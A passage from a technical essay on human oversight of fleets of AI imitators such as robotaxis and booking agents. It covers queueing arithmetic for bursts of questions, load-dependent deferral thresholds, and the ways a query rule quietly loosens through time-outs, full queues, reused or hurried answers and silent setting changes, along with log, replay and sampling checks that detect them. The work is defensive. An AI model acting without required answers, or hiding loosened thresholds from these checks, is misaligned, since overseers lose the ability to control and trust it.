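| New York | 93.5 billion | 27.1 | 2,710 | 5,420 |
| Los Angeles | 71.8 billion | 21.5 | 2,150 | 4,300 |
| Minneapolis | 34.5 billion | 11.7 | 1,170 | 2,340 |

Los Angeles has about 2.1 times as many miles as Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times as many operators. In another calculation, a fleet of 1,000 taxis in a dense city needs at most 1,000 operators, even with batches of 500.

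Daw and colleagues warn that a planner who treats batches as a higher rate of single questions will always hire too few people. Their approximation for batches of equal size changes the square-root rule to

R + √(R × (n + 1) / 2)

where R is again the average number of people busy at once. With a load of 25, the rule gives 30 people for single questions and about 37 for batches of ten, although the total amount of work is the same. They offer this kind of approximation only as a guide to intuition, and it becomes unreliable when batches are rare.

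For a rare shock, it is simpler to plan for one batch at a time. If n copies ask at once, each answer takes s minutes and the last copy should wait no more than W minutes, the operator needs about

n × s / W

people. For 30 copies, two-minute answers and a ten-minute limit, that is six people, and for 60 copies it is 12. The planner should use a long service time here. In a shared emergency, all the questions may be hard for the same reason, whereas the main results of Daw and colleagues assume that the answering times within a batch are independent.

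### Stress tests and spare staff

An operator can measure a burst in advance by giving all copies the same unfamiliar event in a simulation. Engineers record how many copies ask, when the last answer arrives, how long the backlog takes to clear and whether any copy acts without the answer it needed. The tests should include bad timing, such as an event that starts just as the demonstrator leaves for a 30-minute lunch. In that case, the last of 30 copies waits 90 minutes. Each test needs a new event, because the copies learn from the answers and would ask much less the second time.

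The law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author similarly argue that regulators should require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, in a paper quoted by Smart Cities Dive. California has taken a weaker step. Its regulator asked Waymo to describe how it protects riders during operational disruptions, and approved the company's expansion in August, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). A written procedure is useful, but it doesn't show how long the last car would wait. Markey has asked the federal road-safety agency to investigate remote assistance and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

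A burst is easier to contain if software detects it early. The example fleet averages fewer than one question every two minutes. If questions arrived independently, six or more would come within the same two minutes only about once in three working weeks. An alarm set at six would therefore rarely go off by chance, but a burst of 30 would trigger it almost immediately. The software could then stop giving the copies new work and call in more people.

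People on call need time to start. If five extra demonstrators join after 15 minutes, the first one has answered seven or eight of the 30 questions by then, and the last answer arrives after about 23 minutes instead of an hour. Zoox, another robotaxi company that replied to the senator, monitors how busy its agents are and can bring in more of them, transfer requests to another centre or make fewer cars available. An operator of imitators should choose extra demonstrators it wants the copies to imitate, because the copies will learn to handle emergencies as these people do.

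Sharing one large team between several fleets reduces the number of spare staff needed only if the same event is unlikely to hit every fleet at once. Waymo's pool covers several cities, so agents who usually help cars in Phoenix can help in San Francisco during a power cut there. Sharing would not help if a faulty software update confused the cars in every city.

### One answer for the shared cause

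When many copies ask because of the same event, the demonstrator can start with the part their questions share. For the closed airport, the software could first ask her whether she would rebook clients at once or wait for the airport to reopen. The procedure for merging duplicates then removes the questions her answer has settled. If it settles 24 of the 30 cases, the remaining six copies get their answers within another 12 minutes, so the last copy waits 14 minutes instead of 60.

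Waymo's blackout marker works in a similar way. People or software establish once that a district has no power, and all the cars there can use that information. The marker cannot replace questions about local facts, such as whether a pedestrian is crossing at one junction, so a shared answer should cover only the shared cause.

A wrong answer is also more dangerous when it is shared. The agent's mistake about the school bus affected one robotaxi. If software had passed the same "No" to 30 cars as a general rule about buses of that type, all 30 might have driven past children. A second demonstrator should therefore check an answer before many copies rely on it. In the airport example, a two-minute check would raise the longest wait from 14 minutes to 16, which is still far below an hour.

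### Limits on copies in one setting

The operator can also keep bursts small by spreading the copies out. If the 30 copies serve clients in three cities, ten copies to a city, an event in one city causes ten questions. The last copy then waits 20 minutes, and the average wait falls to 11 minutes. In general, the number of copies that one event can affect, times the minutes per answer, divided by the number of demonstrators, should not exceed the longest acceptable wait.

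A setting here means anything whose failure affects many copies at once. Thirty copies in 30 cities still share a setting if they all use the same booking website. The operator should list these shared dependencies and apply the limit to each one. If every copy depends on the same service, only adding demonstrators or shrinking the fleet will reduce the burst.

The operator can reduce the number of copies before a foreseeable event. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 a.m. At least two cars still got into trouble, and one of them blocked traffic at a flooded junction. Running fewer cars probably limited the disruption, but no published figure shows by how much.

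### A safe stop for the whole fleet

Some copies will have to wait however many people are available, and the wait must not do harm. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, has not reached a safe state. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, requires that a late answer not affect safety, so a truck that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without help.

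A stop that is safe for one copy may be unsafe for 100. If 100 robotaxis pull over in the same district, they can fill every parking space and block the streets that ambulances use. In an office, one copy that locks a customer database for ten minutes causes a short delay, but 30 copies that each lock a different part of it can stop the whole business. The stress test should therefore make all affected copies stop together and keep them stopped until the last answer arrives. This would also reveal resources that run out during a long wait, as the robotaxis' batteries did in July.

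If the stop fails this test, the copies should ask or stop earlier, like the delivery robot that resolves its uncertainty on the pavement. A robotaxi could pull over before it enters a district where the traffic lights are out, and a travel-agency copy could warn its client of a delay before an offer expires. If the copies have no harmless place to wait, the operator should run no more copies than the available people can answer before waiting becomes dangerous.

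## Setting the query threshold under load and checking that it holds

Even an operator who plans for bursts will sometimes have more questions waiting than the demonstrator can answer soon. If alpha stays fixed, the copies keep asking and waiting, and the fleet does less work. If the software instead weighs the delay from asking against the risk of mistakes, the copies ask less as the backlog grows, so the fleet does more work but with less guidance from the demonstrator.

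### A threshold that falls as the queue grows

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the optimal rule of this kind for a language model that can refer questions to a limited, shared group of human experts. In their setting, at most one question arrives in each round, and the experts are always right. The model drafts an answer, and the software receives a confidence level, such as how many of 20 generated answers agree. The software either sends the draft out or refers the question to the experts' queue. It receives feedback on whether a draft was correct only if it refers the question, and only after an expert has answered it.

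A wrong answer costs c_e, a referral costs c_exp, and each question in the queue costs c_hold per round. Let h be the probability that a draft at a given confidence level is right. Sending it out then costs c_e × (1 − h) on average. Referring it costs M, which is c_exp plus the expected increase in later costs from having one more question in the queue. The software should therefore refer the question if

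h < 1 − M / c_e

The right-hand side is an accuracy threshold, so lowering it means fewer questions. Raising a query threshold on an imitator's uncertainty has the same effect.

Saketos and colleagues prove that M never falls as the queue gets longer. Working backwards from the last round, they show that each additional waiting question adds at least as much future cost as the one before it. The accuracy threshold therefore never rises as the queue grows. The queue has a fixed number of places, and once it is full, the software sends out every draft, however doubtful.

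In the main tests, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each round of waiting costs 0.03. The queue has eight places, and an expert finishes a question in a given round with probability 0.35. The highest possible accuracy threshold is then

1 − (0.25 + 0.03 × 0.65/0.35) = 0.694

The table shows the last round's threshold, calculated from the paper's formulas. The threshold is no higher in earlier rounds, because a referral can also delay later questions.

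| Questions already in the queue | Threshold if an error costs 1 | Threshold if an error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.694 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.351 | 0.994 |
| 7 | 0.094 | 0.991 |
| 8 (full) | no referrals | no referrals |

With an error cost of 100, the software in this last round refers almost every doubtful draft until the queue is full, and then it refers none. A high error cost does not protect the system at that point, because the model does not let the software hold a draft until a place becomes free, the way a blocked copy does. A draft with an even chance of being wrong would go out at an expected cost of 50, although a review costs only 0.25.

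A separate simulation shows how much accuracy this kind of rule can lose. The language model alone would be right 68% of the time. The percentages below include the experts' answers.

| Chance that an expert finishes a question in a round | Average questions in the queue | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 99.4% |
| 80% | 0.37 | 96.0% |
| 50% | 0.74 | 88.6% |
| 20% | 0.74 | 77.1% |

The last two rows have the same average queue, but wrong answers are twice as common in the last one. An operator who watched only the queue would not notice the difference.

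### Learning which answers to trust

At the start, the software does not know how accurate the drafts are at each confidence level. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues, KL-PBD, uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. After n reviews at one level, this is the smallest value q, no higher than the observed average, for which

n × kl(average, q) ≤ log T + log log T

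Here T is the number of rounds, and kl measures how strongly the average review counts against q. With 100,000 rounds, ten correct drafts out of ten give a plausible minimum of 0.25, so the software keeps referring such questions while the queue is short. Raising the minimum above the highest threshold, 0.694, would take 39 correct drafts in a row.

A learner that relies on the plain average can stop requesting reviews after just one. If the first reviewed draft is correct, the average is 100%, and the software accepts all further drafts at that level. Apart from questions already in the queue, it then gets no more reviews there, so it cannot detect the error. If the true accuracy is 50%, this happens half the time. In one set of 100 runs, such a learner referred between 15% and 31% of questions, and its excess cost ranged from 11 to more than 10,000. Runs with fewer referrals tended to have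 higher excess cost. An imitator whose alpha is too large can fail in the same way if it drops the true model and stops querying.

Regret measures how much worse an algorithm does than the best policy that knows every accuracy and faces the same queue. For K confidence levels, the regret of KL-PBD grows no faster than √(K × T), up to logarithmic factors. If every accuracy is clearly above or below the relevant thresholds, it grows only like K × log T. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

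The tests used three small Qwen models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). Over 100,000 questions, the regret of KL-PBD was equivalent to between 100 and 452 wrong answers. A less conservative version reduced this to between 35 and 159. Treating the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right worked fairly well in some of the mathematics tests, but on the medical questions its regret was at least 20 times that of the less conservative version. On those questions, the two Qwen3 models were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed.

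Rules that ignored the queue usually did much worse. With slow experts, the queue was full in 41% to 56% of rounds under these rules, which then had to accept the next draft, however unreliable. A fixed threshold therefore protects a fleet only if copies stop when they cannot get an answer. KL-PBD's low regret does not show that it is safe, because regret is measured against a policy that also sends out more wrong answers when experts are busy. The content-moderation rule of Lykouris and Weng also allows more errors when experts are busy.

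### What a fixed alpha guarantees for a fleet

As mentioned earlier, an imitator with a fixed alpha ever drops the true model with probability at most alpha/w, where w is that model's starting weight. The proof by Cohen and colleagues follows the inverse of the true model's weight. In the earlier two-model example, suppose Model 2 is true and starts with weight 0.5, so the inverse is 2. If the demonstrator picks A, the inverse rises to 2.5, and if she picks B, it falls to 1.25. She picks A 60% of the time, so the expected value after one answer is

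0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 2

In general, an answer never raises the expected value, and a step without an answer changes nothing. A positive quantity that starts at 1/w and does not rise on average reaches 1/alpha with probability at most alpha/w.

This limit does not depend on the number of steps, so it also holds for a fleet with a shared posterior, under the conditions given earlier. Answers may come late, as long as their order does not depend on their content. If the demonstrator answers "yes" faster than "no", the posterior will be based on too many yeses for a while.

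Suppose alpha/w is 0.1% and the real risk is as high as this limit. If a fleet of 100 copies shares one posterior, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them lose the true model. If the copies learn separately and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 9.5%, but it is practically impossible for all 100 to fail at once. The expected number of failed copies is 0.1 in both cases. Sharing is safer if a single copy could do irreversible damage, while separate learning is safer if serious damage would require many copies to make the same mistake, such as cancelling every booking at one hotel.

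The guarantee becomes weaker if the software raises alpha under load. Suppose it uses 0.001 when the queue is short and 0.1 when the queue is long. With a starting weight of 0.5, the limit on the probability of losing the true model rises from 0.2% to 20%, because the proof has to allow for the largest alpha the software may use. After two answers of B, Model 1 has a weight of about 0.06. With the same evidence, a copy would then ask with probability 0.3 when the queue is short and never when it is long.

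Making alpha ten times smaller reduces the limit on this failure tenfold but raises the theoretical limit on queries tenfold. The actual increase in queries can be much smaller. In the travel-agency experiment, the earlier estimate implies about ten more answers per client, or 30 on top of the measured 487. For simple work, an operator can therefore be much more cautious than the theoretical limit suggests.

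### How unlikely a bad event must be

While the true model stays in the top set, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues about unlikely events limits how likely the imitator can make a bad event. Their proof implies that this limit is below 100% only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is less than

exp(−t^(2/3) × S^(1/3))

where t is the number of steps and S is the limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities. The exponent is the limit on the expected number of queries in t steps. For a fleet whose copies take turns, t is the total for all copies. The table applies this to the two-model example with alpha at 0.1, where S is 120,000.

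| Copies | Steps per copy | The demonstrator's probability must be below roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 10^21 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 10^461 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 in 10^9943 |

Nobody could show that a person is this unlikely to do something, so an operator cannot use the theorem to approve a fleet. The theorem does establish that a limit exists, even in a world without restarts.

The factor of 1 + q per step, derived earlier from the same proof, is more useful to an operator. The query probability q cannot exceed 1, so the factor for 100 steps is at most 2^100, or about 10^30, which is far better than the theorem's figure. When q equals 1, the demonstrator makes the choice herself, so the factor for that step is exactly 1.

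This suggests a stricter rule, which is a derivation and has no published test. A copy always asks if its query probability is above a small threshold u, and otherwise follows the usual random rule. Over N copies with T steps each, any course of events is then at most

(1 + u)^(N × T)

times as likely as with the demonstrator. If u is 1/(N × T), this factor stays below 2.72. An event that she would cause once in a million runs would then happen at most 2.72 times in a million, plus the risk alpha/w of losing the true model. Alpha must therefore be around a millionth of w if the total is to stay near that level. The result also requires fairness, so it covers only tasks that really pause while a copy waits.

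For one copy with 1,000 steps, u is 0.001, and for 100 such copies it is 0.00001. A larger fleet therefore needs a stricter rule to give the same overall protection, but a cost-minimising rule becomes looser if the larger fleet lengthens the queue. In the two-model example, the copies still need a total of seven or eight answers on average under the stricter rule, but they ask for them one after another. With a longer list of models, the total could rise a great deal, and only a pilot would show by how much.

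### When the threshold may respond to load

There is a good case for a flexible threshold when every possible mistake does limited harm, because waiting can do harm too. A client stranded at an airport may prefer a reasonable hotel now to the expert's choice tomorrow. If a bad hotel and a night on the floor are comparably bad, the rule of Saketos and colleagues directs the expert's time to where it prevents the most harm. Under a rule that ignores the queue, she may spend two minutes on a small doubt while a worse problem waits.

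This reasoning adds up costs, which does not work for a mistake that cannot be recovered from. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. Suppose 1,000 steps each carry a 0.1% risk of irreversible harm. The chance of avoiding harm in all of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With an error cost of 100, the cost-minimising rule would refer none of these steps to the human, even with an empty queue, because their 99.9% accuracy exceeds the highest threshold, 99.7%.

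A higher penalty for errors would change that, but nobody knows the right penalty for an unbounded harm. Cohen and colleagues argue that people keep the chance of devastating events below 1%, and that the lower the probability, the larger the loss we should assume it could reflect. If the demonstrator would never take some action, the reason may be arbitrarily important. The imitator does not need to know the reason or measure its importance, as long as it asks the demonstrator.

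In a fleet, long queues and unfamiliar situations tend to occur together, which conflicts with Saketos and colleagues' assumption that the accuracy at each confidence level does not depend on the backlog. For example, when an airport closes, 30 copies might ask at once because none of them has seen a closed airport. If the queue has eight places, 22 of them would act without the demonstrator's help.

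The operator should let the threshold change with load only for actions that the copy can undo and whose worst possible outcome is known. For all other actions, alpha should stay fixed and the copies should wait for the demonstrator. Someone has to sort the actions into these two groups before a queue forms, because a long queue makes it tempting to call an action reversible when it isn't.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, similarly lets automated policies handle low-risk, reversible actions but has a person review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. An imitator asks mainly about novel cases where its confidence is low, so few of its queries would qualify for automatic handling.

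### Reducing the load without loosening

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends a maximum review load per person. When the load exceeds this maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers, none of which changes when an agent has to ask.

The table compares such measures in the earlier finite-source example. The baseline has 40 copies that each work for an hour between questions and one demonstrator who takes two minutes per answer.

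| Change | Copies working | Minutes to an answer | Demonstrator busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 21 | 99% |
| Run only 22 copies | 20.3 | 5.1 | 68% |
| Add a second demonstrator | 38.0 | 3.1 | 63% each |
| Give up the tenth of the work that causes half the questions | 38.0 | 5.8 | 70% |
| Learn until the question rate halves | 38.4 | 5.0 | 64% |
| Loosen the rule until the question rate halves | 38.4 | 5.0 | 64% |

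Running fewer copies is always possible and takes effect immediately. Here it cuts output by about a third, but it also brings the demonstrator's workload below the 70% mark. Adding a second demonstrator avoids that loss if the two experts agree, but changes what the copies imitate if they don't.

Giving up some of the work is attractive when a small, recognisable part of it causes many questions. The travel agency might keep trips with several connecting flights for its human staff. This fails if nobody can recognise the difficult cases in advance, because a copy will discover them halfway through the work.

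More learning before expansion is the only measure in the table that makes the copies better informed, but it can take a long time. On the pilot curve described earlier, the fleet would need about five times as much experience to halve its question rate. The extra learning also does little for clients whose tastes are new.

The last two rows are identical, so an operator who looks only at output and waiting times cannot tell the fleet that has learned what the demonstrator would do from the one that has stopped asking her. In the loosened fleet, copies would go ahead without an answer about 150 times in an eight-hour day where they would previously have asked.

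If an answer cannot come in time, the system can refuse the action. *SARC* defines a reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo an action without growing costs. If no operator can handle the case within that window, the action counts as denied. This time-out does not loosen the rule, as long as doing nothing is harmless.

But *SARC* judges a queue by its average wait, which is too lenient. With 30 copies, the average wait of 9.2 minutes fits within a ten-minute window, but more than a third of the questions would still wait longer than that. The framework also allows designers to pass fewer cases to people when waits are too long, which in a fleet of imitators would mean loosening the query threshold.

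### Forms that loosening takes

An operator can loosen the rule without ever deciding to. The table lists five ways in which this can happen.

| Form | What happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed setting | Someone raises alpha or the query threshold | Replay old situations with the beliefs the copies had then |
| Time-out | A copy acts when its question expires | Count actions that follow an expired question |
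| Full queue | The software drops a question and the copy acts | Compare questions sent with questions received |
| Reused answer | The software applies one answer to cases it does not settle | Recalculate each case's query probability after the answer |
| Hurried answer | The demonstrator replies without looking properly | Plant cases with known answers in quiet and busy hours |

Hurried answers are the hardest to detect, because every question still gets a reply. Bartolucci and Vivo show that careless checking can be a rational response to a queue. In their model, the chance that an error escapes falls with review time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose 20% of unchecked drafts contain an error, and even a very long review would miss errors in 2% of drafts. If each minute of review removes 63% of the avoidable errors that remain, a two-minute review leaves errors in 4.4% of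 drafts and a one-minute review leaves them in 8.6%.

Each minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays the rest of the queue. As congestion grows, the best policy in the model is to raise the risk threshold for checking a draft and to spend less time on each check. A demonstrator does the latter when they skim a client's history because 20 copies are waiting.

To detect this, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known failures among the cases, measuring how many the reviewers catch, and tracking the time per review. An imitator's demonstrator chooses an action rather than approving a draft, so each planted case needs one clearly right choice. For example, the history might mention a nut allergy only on its second page. If she gets 95 of 100 such cases right in quiet hours and 80 of 100 in busy hours, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The operator should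 then shorten the queue, since reminding her to be careful would not remove the pressure.

### Logs and replays

For every step, the software should record the query probability, alpha, the version of the posterior, whether the copy asked, and whether it got an answer before acting. If the rule is a fixed threshold, no step above it should lack an answer, and even one exception shows that something has gone wrong.

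The random rule of Cohen and colleagues needs a different test, because a copy with a query probability of 0.3 rightly acts alone seven times in ten. Engineers can add up the query probabilities over a week and compare the total with the number of questions that were answered or correctly withdrawn by the software. If the probabilities add up to 1,000 and only 850 questions are accounted for, the gap of 150 is almost five times the typical random variation, so expired or dropped questions are a likely cause.

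Engineers cannot use these logs to detect a change in how the software calculates uncertainty. If a new version gives lower query probabilities, every step will still appear to follow the rule. To find such changes, engineers can store 500 past situations with the posterior that the copies had at the time, and run both versions on them. If the old software gives a query probability above 0.1 in 100 of them and the new software does so in only 60, learning cannot explain the difference, because both versions used the same posterior.

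Engineers can use the same replay to test for a hidden response to load. They run each situation once with an empty queue and once with 50 simulated questions waiting. If alpha is fixed, the two query probabilities must be identical.

Engineers should repeat the replay whenever the fleet grows, and compare questions per working copy-hour before and after. The example fleet of 30 copies sends about 1,040 questions in a 40-hour week. If questions arrive independently, this number typically varies by about 32, so a fall of 10% would stand out. Learning should reduce the rate gradually, and mostly for types of work the demonstrator has already answered questions about. A sudden fall across all types on the day of an expansion suggests that the threshold has loosened. Without the replay, a lower rate is hard to interpret, as it was after Waymo changed its confirmation rules.

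### Reviewing cases in which no copy asked

A log shows whether the copies followed the rule, but copies that follow it perfectly can still be wrong about what the demonstrator would do. She should therefore regularly answer a random sample of the situations in which copies acted alone, without seeing what they did. Twelve a day would take up 5% of the 240 answers she can give.

The demonstrator may vary her choices, so one that differs from the copy's is not necessarily a mistake. Engineers should compare her answers with the models' probabilities. In 200 sampled cases, she should choose something with a combined probability below 1% about twice at most. If she does so ten times, the models are wrong about her. The sample should include enough cases from busy hours to show whether the mismatch grows with the backlog.

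Sampling is much less useful for rare disasters. If 300 sampled cases contain no serious mistake, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 1%. At 12 cases a day, this takes 25 working days. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases, or 250 working days, and showing that it is below one in a million is impractical. For irreversible harm, the operator has to rely mainly on a strict rule and on checking the logs to confirm that the copies obeyed it.

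The sample can also repair a failure that the query rule alone cannot. In the two-model example with alpha at 0.1, six answers of A in a row can wrongly remove Model 2 from the top set and end the questions. The software still keeps Model 2, with a weight of 0.08. If the demonstrator picks B in a sampled case, which happens 40% of the time, Model 2's weight rises to 0.26 and it returns to the top set. All copies that share the posterior then start asking again. Adding sampled answers to the posterior does not weaken the alpha/w limit, as long as the software does not select them based on their content. Engineers still have to use the log to find out what the copies did while the true model was missing from the top set.
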